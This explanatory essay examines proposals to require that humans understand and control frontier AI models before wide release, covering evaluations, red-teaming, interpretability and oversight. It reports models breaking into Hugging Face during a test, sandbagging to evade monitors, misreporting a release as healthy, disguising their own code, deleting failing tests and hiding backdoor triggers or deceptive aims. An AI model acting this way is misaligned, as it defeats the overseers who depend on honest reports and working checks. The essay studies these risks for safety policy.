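# Requiring humans to understand and control AI systems before release

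## What a pre-release requirement is, and how AI models are released now

A pre-release requirement is a rule that forbids the release of an AI system until someone has shown that it meets a specified condition. Some researchers, companies and lawmakers want such a rule for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The rule would forbid wide release of a powerful AI system until someone has shown that humans understand it and can control it. Wide release here means making a model available to the general public or to customers at large, through a service or as a download.

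### The six parts of a requirement

The sentence leaves open which systems count as powerful, who does the showing and what happens to a company that fails. Any rule of this kind has to specify six things, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, specified most of them for a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* starts from nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, where the provider has to show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it. Russell accepted that a product would stay off the market if its provider couldn't show this.

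| Part | What the rule has to settle | Russell's answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Which AI systems does it cover? | All of them, for the basic requirements |
| Act | Which step does it forbid: training, internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside its own company) or wide release? | Deployment or sale |
| Showing | What must someone show? | That the system meets set criteria, such as not copying itself or breaking into other computers, and that a shutdown mechanism works on it and its copies |
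| Burden | Who must show it? | The provider |
| Judge and standard | To whom, and how strong must the proof be? | A new federal agency would make rules; the strength of proof stays open |
| Consequence | What follows without the showing? | No sale; a system that misbehaves later leaves the market, perhaps with a fine for the provider |

Changing the answer to any of these questions changes the rule. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told the New York Times in May 2023 that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". His version is close to the one-sentence rule, but it restricts training a larger model rather than releasing one widely. A rule about wide release would still let a company train the model and use it in-house indefinitely.

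The hardest part of a pre-release requirement to specify is what someone must show. Russell told the senators that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would stop exactly the systems that threaten human existence. He wrote that his own basic requirements were necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Why developers have to test what they have made

According to Russell, for most of the history of AI, researchers broke a task into parts, worked out each part mathematically and could usually predict what a change in the design would do. This made AI a branch of engineering much like aeronautics. Deep learning changed that. A deep-learning model is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between them is called a weight. During training, an algorithm processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights whenever the model's output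 misses the target. The largest models have billions or trillions of weights. Engineers don't choose these individually or write the procedure that the finished model follows.

Russell called the result a black box, in the sense that engineers can look at every number inside the model but mostly can't say what the numbers mean. He added that language models may be forming objectives of their own, and that "we have no way to find out what they are".

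Parts of the testimony are now out of date. Russell gave multi-digit addition as something language models could not do, and he doubted that they could deliberate at length before answering, which current models do routinely. The point about opacity has held up better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, though interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, is an active field. It also found that developers cannot always predict what behaviours a new model will develop in training.

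A developer trains a model first and finds out afterwards what it can do. In a case from June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how well several models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained its newest models for this task, but they beat specialised models that other researchers had built for work on proteins. Anthropic learned from the test that its models had a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

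### From training to open weights

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and a pre-release requirement could apply at any of them. The stages differ most in how much the developer can still undo. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went through most of these stages.

Developers begin by training the model in two stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from data. In post-training, developers refine it for use, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Developers can still undo nearly everything at this point, since they can pause the run, return to an earlier snapshot or delete the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused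 some of Astra's training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back certain larger runs for future versions until late August.

The reason for the pause was that in July, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Astra was not one of them, but the incident showed that a model can do damage before release, and deleting the model afterwards does not undo a break-in. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The Hugging Face case supports him on harm that a model causes by its own actions, but much less on misuse. Wide release remains a real barrier to misuse because a criminal or a hostile state cannot ordinarily use a model that has never left the company.

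Companies usually deploy a model internally next. Before staff could use Astra, OpenAI made it pass an evaluation of its alignment, which roughly means whether it acts as its developers intend. A company can withdraw a model from its own staff at any time, but the code the model wrote and the decisions people based on its reports remain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists shortcomings of the model Claude Mythos 5, including that it reported a production release as healthy without checking enough and tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Outsiders rarely see this stage. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

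Some models then go to a limited group. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and OpenAI at first kept Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small set of testers. The developer knows who these users are and can cut any of them off. Anthropic has since made the split between limited and general access permanent. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

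A developer that releases a leading model through its own servers can withdraw it from the whole market within days of launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from the model, the company switched it off for all customers, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Access returned on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The dispute was about foreign access, and nobody was enforcing a duty to show understanding or control of the model.

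The developer cannot withdraw what the model has already produced, including outputs that can be used to build other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Anthropic thought the risk serious enough to equip Fable 5 with detectors for distillation attempts.

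Publishing a model's weights for download cannot be reversed. Meta has done this with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep it, share it and train the safeguards out of it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. For a model with open weights, a check before release is therefore the last check that applies to every user. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon appear in one that anyone can download.

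### What developers check before release

Developers now usually do three things. They run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, often with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. They red-team the model, which means that people or automated systems try to make it misbehave. They publish what they found in a document called a system card. Many companies also set capability thresholds in advance and state which safeguards each threshold requires. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

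OpenAI's evaluation of Astra is an example of how such testing proceeds. Under the company's framework, one way for a model to count as "Critical" in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. While working on that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, and it produced a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold for "Critical".

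Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to look for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short first session. These results illustrate a general weakness of red-teaming. What a red team finds depends on who is on it, how many attempts they get and what access they have, so not finding a flaw is poor evidence that none exists.

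Outside testers often have limited access to models. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they frequently share a single, usage-capped connection with other testers. Even this access depends on the company's goodwill. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers topics including weapons, hacking, alignment and the model's awareness of being tested. That is far more than most industries publish about a new product. But the card is dated the day of the launch, so the public could read the evidence only once the model was out. Sixteen days later, Anthropic corrected the summary of one risk from "low" to "very low". A card like this discloses a decision the developer has already made. Bengio and colleagues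 found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release. A few new laws have begun to make some of these practices mandatory.

### The argument from inability

Most of this testing rests on the argument that if a model lacks an ability it would need to cause a certain kind of catastrophe, releasing it will not bring that catastrophe closer, whatever its users want and whatever goes on inside it. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies had relied on this reasoning for a couple of years, mostly without stating it. By this reasoning, a model that failed a biology quiz was not going to help anyone build a bioweapon.

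This argument is stronger than it looks. It doesn't require understanding the model's internals or trusting its goals, and it holds even if every safeguard fails. It was probably sound for weak models.

An inability argument, which says a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, fails once the model passes the tests. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, came out in 2023, and models reached human level on it within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of laboratory biology, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% at correcting faulty lab instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. A model with high scores is not necessarily dangerous, but its developer can no longer use the tests to argue that it is harmless. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that he expected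 inability arguments to fail within about a year. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

The argument that a model is unable to cause harm holds up better for some kinds of harm than for others. In June 2026, Anthropic still made this argument about automated AI research, where it judged Mythos 5 to be well below the level of Anthropic's own engineers. For biological and chemical weapons, it treated the model as able to help with known agents. It judged the model to be below the threshold for novel agents, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

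A low score is also weaker evidence of inability than it used to be. It was never proof, since testers might have prompted the model badly, but they could at least assume that the model was not holding back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection in tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This is evidence that Astra can underperform on purpose, but not that it does so habitually, since OpenAI set up those conditions deliberately and found Astra more respectful of safety restrictions than its predecessor. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, meaning that the model could tell it was being tested, and the model did not always mention this in its written output.

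Harder tests help, but they are expensive to build. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a tougher version of one popular hacking benchmark would need unpublished security flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that Russia and North Korea also bid for them.

Companies have responded by conceding that their models could do dangerous things and arguing that safeguards will stop them. OpenAI released Astra on this basis. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, and it added filters and monitors to catch what gets through. These extra layers matter a good deal, because the model failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve. Fable 5 works differently. When a detector flags a request about hacking or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. For those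 topics, the safety argument is again that the model can't do the dangerous thing, but this holds only if the detector catches the request.

An argument from safeguards needs much more evidence than the one it replaces. The developer must know how the model tends to behave, including when nobody seems to be watching, and keep the safeguards working against inventive attackers for as long as the model is on the market. Demands for understanding and control are persuasive because an argument from safeguards depends on both.

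A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep safeguards in place. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful use, as an attacker might, and reported that even these stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This was the strictest form of the argument from inability. Removing dangerous material from the training data can keep that argument valid for longer, and Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist such retraining ten times better than defences added later. But once a model has the dangerous ability, its developer has no comparable second argument for publishing the weights, because a competent user can train away the refusals and run the model without monitoring.

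## What it means to understand an AI system

A developer that relies on safeguards has to know how its model tends to behave. Supporters of a pre-release requirement usually express this as a demand that humans understand the model. But "understand" can refer to several kinds of knowledge, and a developer can have one without the others.

Suppose a coding model sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. One engineer may know which computations inside the model lead to the deletion. Another may know nothing about those computations but correctly predict that the model will delete tests in about 2% of projects. A third may know that training rewarded the model whenever all the remaining tests passed, even if it had deleted the failing ones. The executive who has to approve the release may not know how this behavior could affect a customer whose code nobody else checks.

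### Four senses of understanding

Researchers who study the inside of AI models mostly use "understanding" to mean knowledge of how a model works internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

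Closing the gap takes reverse engineering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides into three steps. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, they revise it or divide the network differently. One of the paper's examples shows why this work is necessary. A small network had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers discovered this only after the network had learned the task.

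Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. This definition is demanding because a diagram of a mechanism doesn't count as understanding unless someone can use it for such a purpose.

Understanding an AI system can also mean being able to predict its behaviour, which a person can do without examining its internal workings. Predictions can be as narrow as which word a model will write next or as broad as how often it will mislead users over a million conversations. A rule that required prediction would have to specify which kind.

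Understanding an AI system can also mean knowing why training produced that particular model. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Engineers understand the code well enough to teach it to students, and according to Lillicrap and Kording, it is far more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to change the system. But understanding the code isn't enough to explain why training gave a particular result. The same training process might produce a model that is honest or one that is honest only when someone is likely to check, and an engineer can't tell from the code which one it produced.

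The last sense concerns the person who decides whether to release the system. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) takes it from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, for whom understanding a topic means being able to use one's grasp of it to reason, explain and act, not just collecting facts. Robin Bloomfield, who works on the safety of critical systems at City St George's, University of London, generalises the principle, from UK nuclear regulation, that the people who make a decision must understand the relevant risks well enough to decide validly and to accept responsibility. A company with an excellent interpretability team can still fail to meet this standard if the person who signs the release does not understand what the team found.

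### Two hard cases

Researchers could label every part of a model and still nobody might be able to predict its next action. Lillicrap and Kording describe a similar case, in which engineers have, in a sense, a complete description of a trained network but can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording explain this in terms of how far a skill can be compressed into a short list of rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list for the board game Go, and any short list leaves out a great deal that matters. They expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because most of what such networks learn comes from a complicated world. A full set of labels would then be too long for anyone to use.

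Some scientists hope for a coarser description, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this would work for brains, which they treat as closely analogous to trained networks, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by a lifetime's history. But their argument is about describing everything a network can do, and a regulator needs much less. It might be enough to know whether the model will try to copy itself out of the company's computers, and labels could settle this if they let engineers find and disable the parts involved. Researchers don't yet know whether dangerous behaviour sits in parts that can be separated so neatly. Lillicrap and Kording also wrote before researchers could extract interpretable features from models with billions of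 parameters, which Barez and colleagues date to mid-2024. Labels that don't allow prediction have some value, but they meet a requirement to understand the model only if they support a practical use of this kind.

The opposite case is a model whose behaviour people can predict well but can't explain, and OpenAI's pre-release testing offers a real example. OpenAI takes recent user conversations with its existing models, has an unreleased model write new replies, and counts how often they contain each kind of misbehaviour. After release, it runs the same count on real traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* (2026) reports that the company tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any usage data, so they couldn't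 have adjusted the forecast to fit the data.

The forecasts were informative, though making them did not require anyone to know how the model works. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that they clearly beat simpler baselines for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The new model also showed about as much evaluation awareness in the simulation as it later did in real use, unlike in traditional tests.

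Such a forecast would be enough for many products, and regulators approve some medicines without a known mechanism. But the forecast holds only for conditions like those of the sample. If a model did something disastrous once in 100 million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million would almost certainly not include an example. OpenAI's researchers also had trouble simulating realistic results from the tools a model uses, and a model that acts through tools can do more damage than one that only talks. Outsiders also can't see real conversations, which are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public chat data could be used instead.

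Predicting a model's behavior without being able to explain it therefore supports only the claim that ordinary use will go on roughly as before. Such prediction is least reliable for a model that behaves well in every ordinary conversation but would misbehave in an unusual one.

### Hubinger's understanding-based standard

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, based a 2023 proposal on that weakness. Companies had begun to publish the results of behavioural tests, such as the test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and survive without human help. Hubinger welcomed these tests for finding out what a model can do, but he did not trust them to show whether its aims are safe.

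Hubinger's main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own aims and acts as its developers want during training and testing because this serves those aims. Testers then face a capable adversary that is trying to escape detection. Preventing the deception may be easier, because there is no adversary yet. Hubinger feared that governments would settle on the harder approach, detection, and have outside auditors test behaviour without access to the model's internals or training snapshots. He feared that passing would come to mean "safe" and that companies would lose any reason to work on whether their models were deceptive.

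His alternative is an understanding-based standard. An evaluator would judge how well the developer understands "what sort of model they got and why they got it", rather than judging only the finished model. This is mostly understanding in the training sense, and knowing the mechanism is one way to reach it.

Hubinger explained in a follow-up essay, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, why testing capabilities is much easier than testing alignment. A capability test measures whether a model could do something if it tried, while an alignment test measures when it would try. He sorted evaluations by what must be true for their results to be trustworthy.

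| Kind of evaluation | What the testers do | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, no extra training | Give the model tasks as it is | The model is not gaming the test |
| Behavioural, after reinforcement learning | Reward the model for succeeding at the task, then measure it | The model does not avoid trying the actions that would earn the reward |
| Behavioural, after training on examples | Train the model on some examples of the task, then measure it on others of the same kind | The model cannot steer its own training |
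| Understanding-based | Judge how well the developer understands the model | Hubinger wrote "???" |

The first assumption is the weakest. A model could behave well until its input contains something testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but no test will contain this trigger.

Extra training helps evaluators measure a model's capabilities. A model that pretends to be incompetent scores badly, so training pushes it to stop pretending. If the training uses only rewards, the model could still hide a skill by never using it, because there would be no success to reward. Training on worked examples avoids this problem, and Hubinger thought its results would hold until models were well beyond human ability. Neither method helps much with evaluating alignment. A model that pretends to have good aims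 already scores well, so training doesn't push it to be honest, and a test that first trains a model to do something can't show whether it would have done so without that training.

Hubinger added in 2023 that alignment tests were not yet urgent, because most models could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That argument largely no longer holds. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being detected, so evaluators can no longer take the first assumption in the table for granted, though the finding doesn't show that any released model is deceptively aligned.

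Hubinger wanted to keep behavioural tests and link them to the new standard, so that the more capable a model proved to be, the more its developer would have to understand about it. A weak model might need almost no explanation. He also thought the public would find the demand reasonable, since deploying powerful systems that nobody understands is far from normal in other industries.

A good standard should not prescribe a method, because methods change and companies will accept a standard more readily if they can choose their own. Hubinger said he was not asking for one based on mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering approach. The standard must require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and he knew of no one who had understood a model that well. He later added that it should be based on worst-case behaviour. Understanding a model's average behaviour on a narrow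 set of inputs tells a developer little more than an ordinary behavioural test would.

### Why each candidate test falls short

Hubinger considered several existing techniques and judged each insufficient.

Causal scrubbing is a way to check an explanation of a model's behaviour. Researchers state which internal parts matter for the behaviour, alter the rest, and see whether the behaviour changes. A developer could pass with the empty explanation that the entire model matters for everything, because there would then be nothing to alter. Researchers at Redwood Research responded that they were experimenting with penalties for large explanations, and with an adversary that looks for supposedly unimportant parts that have a sizeable effect. These measures fix the worst of the problem, but the check still uses a chosen set of inputs, so it may miss the rare case that matters. It also requires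 every developer to use one particular form of explanation.

In an auditing game, investigators use their tools to tell models apart and find out how they differ. Researchers have since tried such audits on real models. Hubinger objects that success shows the tools are good but doesn't show that a developer understands the particular model it wants to release. Success could still support a claim that the developer's methods are reliable.

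Testers can grade a developer's predictions about a model only in situations they can stage. Prediction is an attractive measure of understanding because everyone wants to predict whether the model will turn on its operators, but testers can't stage that situation. Hubinger saw no reason to assume that skill at predicting behavior in staged situations would carry over to it.

Hubinger's last candidate, which he offered as a loose idea, was to have developers fix a fault only by removing training data. Almost anyone can patch a specific fault by training the model on corrected examples, but fixing it by removal requires knowing which data taught the model the behaviour, which is evidence of understanding. Taken literally, the test would mean retraining a frontier model for every fault, which Hubinger conceded was too expensive. He was also unsure whether the test would be necessary or sufficient.

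He also suggested a weaker standard for a world in which AI advances slowly. Developers would have to explain exactly why each past failure occurred. This is the most practical of his suggestions, since accident investigators do something similar, but it doesn't work if nobody can recover from the first serious failure.

Hubinger left the standard as an open problem, and a legislator could not have turned it into a rule. How much the problem matters depends partly on how likely deceptive alignment is, which researchers dispute. But understanding also matters for models that aren't deceptive, because they can still fail in conditions their testers never tried. A developer who knows why a model behaves well has a better chance of predicting where it will fail.

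### Banning models that developers cannot predict

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed a precise version of the prediction test in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023). Without running their model, developers would predict its output on prompts the government supplies.

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. The developers would have to estimate those probabilities for prompts such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". In a simple version of the scoring, if the model gives a token a 40% chance and the developers estimated 20%, their error is log 0.4 minus log 0.2, or about 0.69. They pass if their average error over all the prompts stays under a fixed limit. Every attempt uses new prompts. Developers may use other AI systems to help only if they can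 predict those systems to the same standard.

The developers would work through a few hundred outputs by hand to be allowed to run the model millions of times. Turner liked that the requirement penalizes unpredictability and gives companies a commercial reason to study their models. It also doesn't depend on any particular theory of how AI goes wrong.

The rule is very strict. Turner thought that even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters probably couldn't meet it without serious effort and a scientific advance, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. He suggested starting with a loose limit and tightening it over time. Readers found ways to cheat. For example, a developer could train the model to be simple and predictable unless a prompt began with a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Turner admitted that this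 loophole concerned him. The rule also requires only that a model be predictable, so read literally, it would let a developer deploy a model that the developer had reliably predicted would do harm.

Hubinger objected that a developer could train a second, similar model and copy its answers without learning anything about the first. Turner replied that his restriction on helper systems already forbade this, since the developer could not predict the second model either. That reply works against the simple version of the objection, but it needs tightening to cover combinations of helpers, because Turner himself doubted that understanding each of several systems means understanding them together.

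Hubinger then gave a harder case, in which a superhuman model with hidden aims pretends to be an ordinary predictor of internet text. The best way to forecast its output is to get very good at predicting internet text. A developer who does this passes the test, and the forecasts hold until the model sees a good opportunity to act on its own aims. Turner suspected that the model's exact probabilities would reveal something about how it produces them. He also suggested testing predictions after someone has altered the model's internal activity, when knowledge of internet text would not be enough. In June 2023 he nonetheless withdrew the claim that passing would be sufficient for deployment. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal because he didn't believe in deceptive alignment.

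Hubinger's case shows that predicting a model's behavior should not be the only condition for release. It does not refute the weaker claim that a developer who fails badly at prediction doesn't understand the model. OpenAI's simulated deployments would not count under Turner's rule, because they run the model and so measure what it does rather than how well anyone at the company understands it.

### Testing the person who decides

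Bloomfield approaches the problem from safety engineering, where companies have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. AI tools now produce fluent safety cases quickly, so a company may have a coherent one that no human really understands.

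Two ideas in Bloomfield's paper explain why people may not notice that they don't fully understand a system. Epistemic debt builds up when a system's abilities grow faster than people's understanding of it, so that they can run it but can't correct it. The illusion of explanatory depth is the common experience of feeling that one understands something until asked to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes "designed friction", meaning deliberate pauses and demands for explanation that expose shallow understanding before anyone bases a decision on it.

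Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turned this into a procedure. It starts from four things that a decision-maker has to understand:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy
- the system in its context, including the environment where it will operate
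- the decision itself, including what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of framing, or why this is the right decision to be making rather than some alternative

A person can understand the first three perfectly and still fail on the last, by answering the wrong question well.

Experts then write an Understanding Basis, a document arguing that the available understanding is enough for this decision. They check that the argument is coherent, withstands objections, and is supported by evidence at each point. They list the simplifications it relies on and ask whether each is true enough for the purpose. One possible simplification in their trial was the assumption that an AI hides its actions much as a human would. They also compare the argument with outside sources and explain any surprising difference.

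The decision-maker responds with a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that "my understanding is sufficient to make decision D" on the basis of the experts' document. This claim needs evidence of five capabilities for each of the four things they must understand. The decision-maker must be able to reason from the evidence to the main claims and explain the argument in their own words. They must also be able to predict how the argument would change if, say, the developer updated the model halfway through, find objections to it, and say how they would revise it if part of its support no longer held. In one suggested test, an expert plants an error in the safety case and the decision-maker has to find it.

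Nobody can master every part of a large safety case, so each part of the statement is labelled either "direct grasp" or "warranted deference". Direct grasp means the decision-maker can reconstruct and defend that part. Warranted deference means they can't, but they know its role and have stated their reasons for trusting the people who can. A register records what the decision-maker has not grasped and whether the decision depends on it. The decision-maker can leave a gap open if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, they have to close the gap, justify deferring to somebody else or refuse to decide.

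### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the procedure on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four, supported by a team leader and by Bloomfield, played the experts and the decision-maker over 12 weeks. They focused on scheming, in which a model secretly works towards aims that its operators don't share.

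The team began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming inside Google. This was little use to RobotCorp because it relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. The team also took Google's threshold for severe harm to be over $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

So the team narrowed the agent's use to product development, added checks on the code and physical safeguards on the robots, and replaced the decision to deploy with a smaller decision about whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. The team also compared the case with guidance on human insider threats and found dangers that the case had missed, such as an AI that influences employees. The team calls the method "generative" because looking for gaps in understanding led to changes in the design. This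 is the best result of the trial, but it comes from the people who devised the method, and no second team worked on the same problem without the method.

In the register, the decision-maker recorded understanding "its role only" for the internal architecture of Gemini 2.5, and judged that the decision depended only on the result. Under this procedure, a company could approve a system with almost no knowledge of its mechanism, as long as its safeguards work regardless of what happens inside the system. Hubinger would presumably object that a capable enough model could get around the safeguards. The register also shows gaps in understanding that do matter. The team had set a target probability of 1 in 10,000 for its main safety claim, but the person responsible for understanding the decision recorded no grasp of where the figure came from.

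The team devised tests of the five capabilities, but nobody took them, so there is no evidence that they distinguish people who understand from people who merely speak well. Four members each handled one of the things to be understood, whereas a real decision-maker would have to understand all four together. The team neither gathered evidence that the new controls work nor analyzed the remaining risk. It listed 18 objections to its own safety case and left 17 unresolved. The trial shows that people can write such documents and learn from writing them, but a regulator could not yet rely on the result.

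### Whose understanding counts

The one-sentence rule requires that "humans" understand a system but doesn't specify which humans. Hubinger and Turner test the developer's understanding. Barrett and colleagues test the understanding of whoever is accountable for the decision, who may be a customer. RobotCorp's chief executive needs to understand robots, code review and factory workers, which Google's engineers know little about. Those engineers also know things about Gemini that no customer can find out. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give customers a safety case for the model itself, stating the conditions under which its claims hold. They report that frontier developers don't currently do this.

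Deference inside a company tends to form a chain, in which a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on the head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the person at the top could prove that such trust is justified. One of their tests illustrates the danger of this reliance by having the decision-maker suppose that the technical team didn't adequately understand a risk either. Somebody in the chain can normally explain the relevant part of a bridge or an aircraft, but there may be nobody who can explain the inner workings of a frontier model.

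A workable rule would need to draw on more than one person's understanding. Each point that safety depends on would need someone who understands it directly, and the person who signs off on the release would need to know which points they are taking on trust. A chief executive could reasonably be required to know what happens if the engineers are wrong, but not to follow the mathematics of a neural network.

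### When an AI writes the explanation

Another AI may increasingly do the work of understanding an AI system. Interpretability agents are language models that run experiments on a model's components and describe what each one does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared one such system with human experts on six tasks from the research literature. The system appeared competitive, but the comparison had several flaws. The language model could have memorised the published answers or made informed guesses. The experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, so matching them did not prove the system right. Comparing final answers also revealed little about how the system had reached them.

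The researchers proposed testing whether components can replace one another in the running model, which doesn't require a human answer for comparison. Roughly, if two parts do the same job, swapping them should change little. This kind of check is useful when an explanation is too long or too strange for people to follow, because they can still test what follows from it. For example, if an explanation names the part responsible for a behaviour, engineers can switch that part off and see whether the behaviour changes.

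A tested explanation of this kind still falls short of human understanding. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good explanation answers a "why" question and helps the listener understand the phenomenon better. If no listener understands the explanation, people have at most a reliable tool. Lillicrap and Kording raised the possibility that only superhuman entities, perhaps future AI systems, will ever understand a trained network. In that case, an AI might understand the model, but the rule's requirement that humans understand it would not be met.

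A reliable instrument could still justify deference, but only if people had grounds for trusting it that don't come from the instrument itself, and if its tests covered the situations that matter. The second condition raises Hubinger's problem with prediction again. Even a formal proof doesn't remove the need for judgement. Bloomfield notes that when software has been proved correct, somebody still has to know whether the proof's assumptions fit the real world.

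An AI model's explanation of a system is not enough if people can neither follow nor test it. They would have to trust one model's claims about another, and those claims deserve the least trust when the model under review, or a closely related one, wrote them. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI inside a company could influence the review of its own safety, for instance by making the documents too complex for the decision-maker to understand. They add that it may be useful to discover that nobody can understand a system. Under their procedure, the decision-maker should not approve the system if the decision depends on that missing understanding and nobody can justify deferring to someone else.

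## What it means to control an AI system

The one-sentence rule also requires that humans can control a system before its wide release. Control is the ability to direct, correct, limit or stop a system in time to prevent harm.

### Control and oversight

Lawmakers and companies often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how people use the two words in management, engineering and AI policy, and distinguished them by timing and purpose. Control prevents failures by acting before or during operation. Oversight means watching and reviewing, which mostly helps people detect a failure, repair the damage or avoid a repeat.

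A bank controls fraud when its software blocks a fraudulent payment. If an auditor finds the payment the next day and the bank reverses it, that is oversight, and it works only because the bank can still get the money back. It would not work for a leak of a patient's medical records, which nobody can reverse.

Oversight prevents harm only when someone can act on the problems it reveals. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming as oversight because finding a flaw before release protects nobody until the developer fixes it or holds the model back. In Article 14 of the EU AI Act, "human oversight" covers both finding problems and acting on them, and includes the power to stop a system.

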